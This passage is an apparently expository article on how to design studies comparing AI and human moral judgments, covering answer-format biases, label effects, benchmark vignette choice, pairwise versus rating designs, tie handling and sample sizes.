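Let p be how often the model favours reporting when "yes" means report, and q how often it does so when "no" means report. Its underlying lean and its bias are then

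lean = (p + q) / 2

bias = p − q

A positive bias is a pull towards "yes", and a negative one is a pull towards "no". Suppose that 40% of people favour reporting however the question is worded, and that the model has a bias of −0.30:

| Question | Model favours reporting | People favour reporting | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" | 25% | 40% | Model 15 points lower |
| "Do you oppose?" | 55% | 40% | Model 15 points higher |
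| Average of both | 40% | 40% | None |

A researcher who asked only the first question would report that the model is more reluctant than people to expose fraud, and one who asked only the second would report the opposite. The error can also hide a real difference. If the model's true lean were 25% and its bias +0.30, the "approve" question would produce 40%, the same as the human figure.

The bias could come from the word "yes" itself, from its usual position as the first option, or from the affirmative verdict it expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in 1.35 million trials with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The trials used 20 established moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others.

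Reversing the order of the options separates a bias towards the word "no" from a bias towards the last option. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the overall bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first. The limit is −1, so the model said "no" to almost everything. The published figures imply that the bias was −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is the bias towards the last option. This model gave fewer usable answers than Huang had planned for, so the exact values are less certain than the direction.

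Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. With these labels, GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever the question proposed. Its bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08, which could be chance. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled the affirmative bias in that format. The model could therefore pass a check that used both "approve" and "oppose" questions and still give skewed answers to a multiple-choice benchmark.

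Every model showed at least one such bias in every setting that Huang tested, and newer models weren't reliably better, although Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at length. The biases mattered most when a model was undecided and almost disappeared when it leaned strongly one way. Wording therefore matters most for real dilemmas, on which a comparison with people is otherwise most interesting. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions correlated strongly with their separate ratings of each option (typically 0.87). The models thus had fairly stable leanings that the yes-or-no format distorted. Huang shows people's choices beside the models' for context, not as a target.

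### "Case 1" and "(A)"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found an earlier example of labels changing how a model compared with people. Kazuhiro Takemoto had reported that several models shared some human preferences in the Moral Machine, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg repeated the test with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and got the same results. But when they changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed.

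With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, so its results didn't reflect a change in whose lives it favored. The test data were also unbalanced. When the two groups differed in number, choosing the first option saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model could therefore appear to share people's preference for saving more lives by always picking the first option, or appear to reject it by always picking the second, regardless of what the dilemma said.

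Balancing the data removes this false preference, and some of the models that Oh and Demberg tested on balanced data showed almost no preference in several categories. A model's answers can still be inconsistent, though. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models they tested with many prompts, gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a dilemma only 12.6% of the time. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. These models are old, and Huang's results are better evidence about recent ones, but the false agreement with people came from the test data and could mislead researchers about any model that tends to choose one label.

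### Cases that are too easy to tell apart

A model can match people closely on one set of cases and poorly on another. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's, which encouraged the idea that models could replace people in some research. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues reworded 30 of those scenarios, changing a few words in each to alter its meaning greatly. They had 374 Americans and four models rate the original or the reworded acts from −4 ("extremely unethical") to +4 ("extremely ethical").

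| Act, original and reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / +0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / +1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 / −1.35 | +3.86 / +3.81 |

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Rewording changed people's average rating of an act by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Centaur, the largest change among the models. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, but its ratings were no closer to people's than the ordinary version's.

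The original correlations are less impressive than they look. People rated 16 of the original acts as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad, with none in between. The published averages imply that a respondent who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings. A model could therefore get a nearly perfect score just by telling good acts from bad ones, even if its ratings didn't reflect that people think some bad acts are much worse than others.

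The lower correlations also need caution. Many of the reworded acts are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and a model might reasonably treat shaving an elder "to shave him" as a typing error. The instructions said that strange wording was intentional, but a model could still give more weight to what people usually write. People's ratings of the reworded acts also covered a narrower range, which tends to reduce a correlation. Neither point explains why GPT-4o-mini rated freeing rightfully convicted prisoners so favourably. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning. Their results support this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and more weakly for the two Llama-based models, which did respond to many of the changes. All four models are now old, and the test would be cheap to repeat on current ones.

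### Finding the facts that matter

A benchmark can also make moral problems too easy by removing everything irrelevant. For example, it might ask whether a friend should report a colleague who is claiming taxi fares for journeys he made on foot. A real message from the friend might describe an office move, a birthday lunch, the walk to a client's building and a pile of forms to countersign before Friday. The friend might not realise that the most important fact is that he is about to countersign a false claim.

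Kilov and colleagues tested both kinds of case. Their first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research, most of which presented the moral issue clearly. Six language models and 22 members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each vignette, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. For each vignette, the researchers kept the best of four to six human responses. Then 590 people compared pairs of responses on each task without being told which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

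The second experiment used 12 unpublished vignettes that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. It also added responses from professional philosophers. The researchers again used the Bradley–Terry model, so we can convert their results into the chance of beating the public's response. These are the figures for identifying the relevant features:

| Source of the response | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
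|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No clear difference |

Three models now did worse than the public at identifying the morally relevant details, and two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also did worse at weighting them. There were no clear differences in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models' main weakness was therefore in picking out relevant details, which they don't have to do when a vignette includes little else. Kilov and colleagues infer that existing benchmarks may substantially overestimate models' moral competence.

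The change in results is good evidence that the choice of cases matters, but it doesn't show why. The new vignettes contained irrelevant detail and were unpublished, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. Either difference could have hurt their performance. The public's responses also came from a new group of 22 people, and the Bradley–Terry scale sets the public at zero in both experiments. If the second group happened to write better answers, every model would appear to have got worse. Testing the same vignettes with and without the irrelevant detail would separate these explanations.

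Surprisingly, the philosophers did not beat the public on any task. Training in ethics may not help with everyday cases like these. The public's responses were also the best of several, which would have narrowed the gap. But the judges were ordinary people too, and as with Appiah's column, they may have missed what the philosophers did better. The same limitation applies to their judgments of the models, so the experiment measures how well each source identified what ordinary readers consider important.

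Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above or below the public depended on the mix of cases. It scored higher than the public on the published vignettes, but lower by a wider margin on the new ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it would have scored slightly below the public. With five published vignettes for every two new ones, they would have roughly tied.

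## How study design can correct the distortions

After collecting the ratings, a researcher can rarely tell how much of an AI's lead came from the format, so the corrections have to be built into the study's design. Each one addresses a particular error. Some of the evidence for them concerns AI advice, but much of it comes from quizzes, paintings and job candidates and may not apply to moral answers.

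### Scales that describe conduct

"Very moral" can mean one thing for a chatbot and another for a person. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by describing the advice that earns each mark. For the expenses case, four points on a seven-point scale might read:

| Mark | The advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | Helps to hide the fraud |
| 3 | Doesn't help to hide it, but ignores the risk to the friend |
| 5 | Warns the friend not to sign false claims and suggests a workable next step |
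| 7 | Also treats the colleague fairly and covers what to do if the claims continue |

A rater who expects little of chatbots now has less room to be generous, because the advice either warns the friend or doesn't. Moore's numerical labels, which nearly removed the error on quiz scores, are the best evidence for this remedy. People also seem able to apply such descriptions to moral material. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three annotators used written instructions to rate the moral intensity of 229 acts, and their median rating matched the researchers' label for 207 of them. This agreement shows that the instructions were clear, but not that they would stop raters from favouring people or machines.

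The drawback is that the researcher has to commit to a moral standard. Small changes in the standard's wording can also change scores substantially. When Zhu and Lazar made some of a benchmark's criteria more general, the average score rose by 18 points.

For a direct comparison, the researcher can replace "much more moral than a typical human" with a count by asking, "Of 100 adults who advised this friend, how many would give morally worse advice than this?" A percentile question of this kind only halved the effect of difficulty in Moore's quizzes, and raters still have to imagine the 100 adults.

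Researchers can check the result by having raters also judge some human answers. If the researchers pick these answers at random and raters count half of any ties, accurate percentile estimates for them must average 50. Suppose the estimates average 62 for the human answers and 70 for the AI's. Raters are then placing ordinary advice 12 points too high, and the AI's lead over the typical person is probably closer to 8 points than 20.

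### Both directions and both orders

Described scales don't stop raters from giving extra weight to the target. Researchers can correct for this by asking half of the raters how the AI's answer compares with the human's, and the other half how the human's compares with the AI's. Half the difference between the two averages is the AI's lead, as with the swapped ratings in the expenses case.

The only extra expense of asking both questions is a second version of the questionnaire. If 400 raters are divided evenly between the two questions and their ratings have a standard deviation of s, the estimated lead has a standard error of s/√400, the same as if all 400 had answered the usual question.

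The swap doesn't correct for a dislike of machines or for too low an opinion of the typical human. Using an actual human answer instead of an imagined one corrects for the low opinion, but not for the dislike.

A side-by-side choice doesn't need one answer to be the target of the comparison, but one still has to come first. Haverals and Martin randomised the position of the passages within each pair and the order of the pairs, so any preference for one side should have cancelled out on average. With a judge model, the researcher can run every pair in both orders, which doubles the cost but shows how often the order alone decided the verdict.

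Balancing the order in which raters read the two answers doesn't remove contrast effects when they score each answer separately. Suppose the AI's answer deserves 5.6 and the human's 5.2, and raters push the score of whichever answer they read second 0.2 points away from the first. The AI's answer gets 5.8 when it comes second, and the human's gets 5.0. Averaged over both orders, the scores are 5.7 and 5.1, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6. The researcher can avoid this by using only each rater's first rating, but this discards half the data.

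### What comparison does well

Comparing options side by side can correct faults that arise when each is rated separately. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman had 554 students act as employers, paid for each correct answer their chosen employee gave on a later test. Each student saw either one candidate or a man and a woman together, and in both cases could take a random person from the pool instead. In the maths version, 65% of those who saw only a man with a score of 9 chose him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 chose her. When students saw these two candidates together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man.

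Gender didn't predict performance on the test, so employers who saw only one candidate were relying on a stereotype. A rater who sees a single answer labelled "AI" may similarly rely on a general opinion of machines, and a human answer beside it would give the rater a better basis for judgment. The analogy is imperfect because the employers could compare numerical scores, which moral answers don't have.

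*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) points out that absolute ratings also have hidden standards. Bohnet and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay more for a small portion overflowing a tiny cup than for a large portion in a half-empty cup. People who saw both, however, would pay more for the large portion. Those who saw one serving had apparently judged it against its cup.

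Comparisons also often produce more agreement than ratings do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings both by choosing between them and by marking them from 1 to 5. Each expert judged the same 50 paintings both ways. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when they chose between paintings and 0.697 when they gave marks. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception, and moral quality is presumably more like these than like brushwork.

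Other studies found similar but less uniform results. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people judged image captions faster and more consistently when making comparisons. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found in a very small survey that comparisons took 45–74% less time but made only some raters more consistent.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of responses that a judge model had scored equally, although the study's reference measure favoured one response in each pair. When the judge compared each pair directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its verdicts were 78.5% accurate. Pairwise judging here mostly recovered real differences that the scores had missed, although the tests of instability suggested that it can also produce false ones.

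However, judges who all prefer the longer answer will agree perfectly without necessarily being accurate. Choices also give only an order, so Zhao and colleagues anchored the scores to paintings whose marks the experts agreed on. With these anchors, two ways of turning choices into scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them.

Researchers cannot infer people's choices from their ratings either. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reports that people's direct comparisons differed from comparisons derived from ratings, and the evidence of a difference was stronger for more subjective tasks. Choices can also contradict one another. Tripathi and colleagues warn that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

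Comparison can also take more work than rating. Comparing every pair among 50 answers takes 1,225 judgments, while rating each answer takes 50. Ranking several answers at once can reduce the work. In simulations by Haak and Schaer, ranking ten texts at a time recovered the true order about as well as a long series of pairwise comparisons, at an eighth of the cost.

A sensible plan is to use choices to detect small differences and described ratings to show how good the answers are. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) recommends first measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers. Moral questions rarely have known answers, but a researcher could create suitable items by taking a decent answer and adding an obvious defect, such as a suggestion that the friend lie to his boss.

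### Letting judges call a tie

A judge who must pick a winner will pick one even if the two answers are equally good. Studies can avoid this by allowing ties. In one collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two models, 29.4% were ties, according to *TODO* (2024). Allowing ties may not be enough when the judge is a model. In some tests, judge models almost never declared a tie between responses that they scored equally.

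Ties create a new problem because the researcher has to decide how to count them. Suppose 12 of 200 choices favour the AI, 5 favour the human and 183 are ties. If the researcher drops the ties, the AI wins 12 of 17, or 70.6%. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the AI wins 51.8%. Someone who read only the first figure would not know that the judges rarely preferred either side.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties but acknowledges that this is a best case, in which each judgment is as informative as possible about direction. Counting the ties in other ways made the margins smaller and increased the number of judgments needed. Reporting all three counts is safest. Separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" would also show the kind of tie, though some judges will press whichever button takes less effort.

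### Which people, and how many kinds

The choice of human answers can decide the result, so researchers need to say where those answers came from. Wei and colleagues reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to work out what a good human baseline requires. They turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, collecting and reporting baselines, and applied it to 115 human baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose models. Based on the results, they argue that researchers collect and document baselines too loosely. Researchers can also use the checklist while planning a study, when they can still fix any problems they find.

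*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks, most of them for models that answer questions about images, and found that 52 had no human baseline. Of the 49 that had one, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit for the people and only one stated the screen resolution. Screen resolution hardly matters for moral advice, but time does, because someone with two minutes will write worse advice than someone with twenty.

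Two other guides are more specific about what to report. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives a benchmark full marks on this point only if its developers include a human score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to disclose any differences between the test given to the AI and the one given to people. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

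That disclosure matters for moral tests too, since some benchmarks have compared people's ratings with models' essays. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) shows how much the answer format can change a model's response. In one example, a Gemma model read a short story about a boy who is scared of failing maths and a girl who finds it too easy. Asked who is bad at maths, the model chose "undetermined" from a list, strongly disagreed on a rating scale that it was the boy, and named the boy when it answered freely. Researchers can correct for this by giving people and models the same answer formats, ideally more than one, and paying for the extra human answers.

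Comparing an AI with several human groups is better than comparing it with one. For the expenses case, a researcher could collect answers from the public, from managers who handle such complaints, and from ethicists. The spread of each group's ratings matters as much as the average. If the public's answers have an average rating of 5.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the ratings follow a bell curve, an AI answer rated 5.6 is rated above about 58% of them. If the standard deviation is 0.4, it is rated above about 69%.

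Expert groups are expensive and usually small, whether the experts write the answers or judge them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), the panel of academics and clergy who compared GPT-4's advice with the newspaper ethicist's received $250 each, and only 11 of them made side-by-side choices. They chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but the margin of error ran from roughly 34% to 75%, so the panel might have strongly preferred either source.

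### Crossing the true source with the stated one

A blind test doesn't show how labels affect people's judgments, and a test with correct labels mixes the effect of the label with the quality of the text. To separate the two, researchers can show each text, regardless of who wrote it, to three groups of people. One group sees no label, one sees "written by a person" and one sees "written by an AI".

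In their main experiment, with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues compared correct labels with none. People chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time without labels and 46.8% with them. They also rated each piece of advice, which shows where the change came from. The published estimates imply these averages on a seven-point scale:

| | No labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's advice | 5.05 | 4.90 |
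| The ethicist's advice | 4.94 | 5.18 |

The fall for GPT-4 could be due to chance, and the rise for the ethicist was larger. Much of the apparent penalty for GPT-4 may therefore have been a bonus for the ethicist.

The same experiment shows how easily a study's design can spoil a comparison. A third group, which saw no advice, preferred AI in only 27.4% of cases, compared with 46.8% among participants who had read good advice. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that a change of question may explain part of this difference, because the third group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the others said which advice was more useful.

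Using some false labels lets researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of who actually wrote the text. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as less relevant when they were labelled as ChatGPT's, but rated questions that AI actually wrote as more relevant than a human teacher's. If all the labels had been correct, these opposite effects would have partly cancelled, and the researchers might have found little difference.

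The study also needs a version without labels. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some judge models agreed slightly less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person" than when it was unattributed, and even less when it was attributed to a language model. Comparing only the two labels would have missed the effect of naming any source. Asking the judge for its reasons can't replace these comparisons, because *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels changed judge models' verdicts but almost never appeared in their explanations.

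A stricter test includes control pairs in which people wrote both answers and the researcher labels one of them "AI" at random. The labelled answer should win half the time, and any other result is due to the label. If it wins 56%, a real AI that also wins 56% under the same label hasn't shown any advantage. If it wins 42%, the label is lowering the AI's win rate. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* also found a penalty from the label, with readers rating human headlines as less accurate when the researchers falsely labelled them as AI-generated.

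Unlabelled control pairs, in which humans wrote both answers, are also useful. The researcher gives one answer in each pair the same editing and layout as the AI's answers. If these answers have a win rate far from 50%, that suggests a fault in the procedure, perhaps that someone corrected the spelling on one side only.

These designs require more participants. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which tested five source conditions on comments about the news, needed an estimated 470 people to detect a small effect reliably. False labels also deceive participants, so researchers need ethical approval and should explain the deception afterwards. Haverals and Martin assigned each person to a single condition, because anyone who saw the labels change could have guessed the purpose of the experiment. Their unlabelled version didn't mention AI, which gave readers less reason to look for it.

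### Should the answers match in length and style?

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues left GPT-4's answers longer than the students' because they wanted answers like those users get. Meincke and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a sample of the ethicist's writing so that differences in style wouldn't drive the ratings. Both decisions are reasonable, but they suit different questions.

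Polish is a confound when judges are comparing the quality of the reasons, but clarity should count when they are comparing how well the advice would serve the friend, because advice he can't follow won't help him. Some matters of style are also moral. For instance, a gentle tone towards someone in distress is a form of consideration, so an editor who gave both answers the same tone would remove some of what the judges should be assessing.

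Correcting for length with statistics has a similar drawback. If the AI's answer is longer because it warns the friend not to sign anything, comparing it only with answers of equal length takes away credit for the warning. The correction is fair if the extra words only repeat the question. Word count can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the extra words.

A better test is to vary the reasons and the style separately. An editor rewrites the person's reasons in the AI's style and the AI's reasons in the person's, without adding or dropping any. Different raters then score the four versions, perhaps with these results:

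| | Person's style | AI's style |
|---|---|---|
| Person's reasons | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| AI's reasons | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The AI's original answer scores 0.6 points higher than the person's, with 0.2 points due to its reasons and 0.4 to its style. The researcher can report all three figures and let readers decide whether style should count. The editor may improve a weak argument while tidying it, so a second person should list the reasons in each version without knowing which is the original. For very short answers such as "lol no", it may be impossible to write a long version that is faithful to the original.

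### One study from question to report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's advice on problems at work meets a stated moral standard, and whether people prefer it to advice from the public. The researcher writes 40 new dilemmas that include the kind of irrelevant detail found in real messages. The model answers each one several times. Five members of the public and two experienced managers also answer each dilemma, with the same instructions and a stated time limit. The researcher draws answers at random from each source, because the best human answers would not represent the public.

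One group of raters scores single answers on a scale like the one for the expenses case. A different group chooses between two answers shown in random order, with ties allowed. Separate groups keep people from adjusting their choices to fit their ratings. Neither group sees labels saying who wrote the answers, but other groups see true and false labels. In every group that compares pairs, some pairs contain two human answers. At the end, raters in the unlabelled groups say who they think wrote the texts, so that researchers can check whether many of them suspected an AI.

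Before collecting anything, the researcher decides how to count ties, what difference would be too small to matter, and how many choices to collect. Lee gives a rule of thumb for the last of these:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here n is the number of choices, excluding ties, needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference, and δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Detecting a win rate of 70% takes about 66 choices, while detecting one of 55% takes about 1,050. A study with 200 choices that finds no clear winner therefore hasn't shown that the two sides are equal.

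The analysis also has to allow for the fact that some raters like the AI's advice more than others do, and that it does better on some dilemmas than on others. Meincke and colleagues used a mixed model, which for choices without ties has the form

log-odds that a rater picks the AI = μ + rater + dilemma

Here μ is the overall preference, and the last two terms are how far that rater and that dilemma depart from the average. Without the dilemma term, the researcher would treat 200 choices about a few problems as if they were about 200 different problems.

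Suppose that 120 of 200 choices in the unlabelled comparison with the public favour the AI, 50 favour the human and 30 are ties. In the separate ratings, the AI's advice averages 5.6 out of 7 and the public's 5.4.

| Result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's win rate without ties | 120 / 170 | 70.6% |
| AI's win rate with ties split | (120 + 15) / 200 | 67.5% |
| Share of all choices favouring the AI | 120 / 200 | 60% |
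| Difference in ratings | 5.6 − 5.4 | 0.2 points |

If the choices were independent, the margin of error on the 67.5% would be about 6 percentage points. If they came from only 20 of the dilemmas, with ten choices each, and choices about the same dilemma had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would be about 10 points. The AI would still be ahead, but the size of its lead would be less certain.

The ratings are less decisive because the difference of 0.2 could be chance. With 200 independent ratings for each source and a standard deviation of 1.2, its margin of error is about 0.24. The result is consistent with the choices, because a small average difference is enough to produce a clear win rate.

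The researcher may report that judges who saw no labels preferred the model's advice in 60% of choices and the public's in 25%, and called the other 15% ties. Either win rate is acceptable if the researcher explains how ties are counted. The researcher may add that both sources scored above 5, the mark for advice that warns the friend and suggests a workable next step, and that the average difference was small. If the plan had defined any difference under half a point as unimportant, the ratings would also support calling the two practically equal on that scale, since the margin of error reaches only 0.44.

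The report should also give the share of each source's answers that fell below 5, because an average of 5.6 can include unacceptable answers. A model that usually gives excellent advice but helps to hide the fraud one time in twenty could still average 5.6.

The researcher should not report that the AI is "70.6% more moral" than people, because a win rate counts preferences without measuring their strength. Nor should the researcher say that 67.5% of people consider AI more moral, since the judges chose between pieces of advice and the figure includes half-counted ties. "Better than humans" is too broad for a comparison with members of the public who had a time limit, especially if the managers' advice did better. The judges read advice about problems at work, so their choices can't show that the model is more virtuous than the people it was compared with, or that it would behave better if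 it were handling the expense forms itself.
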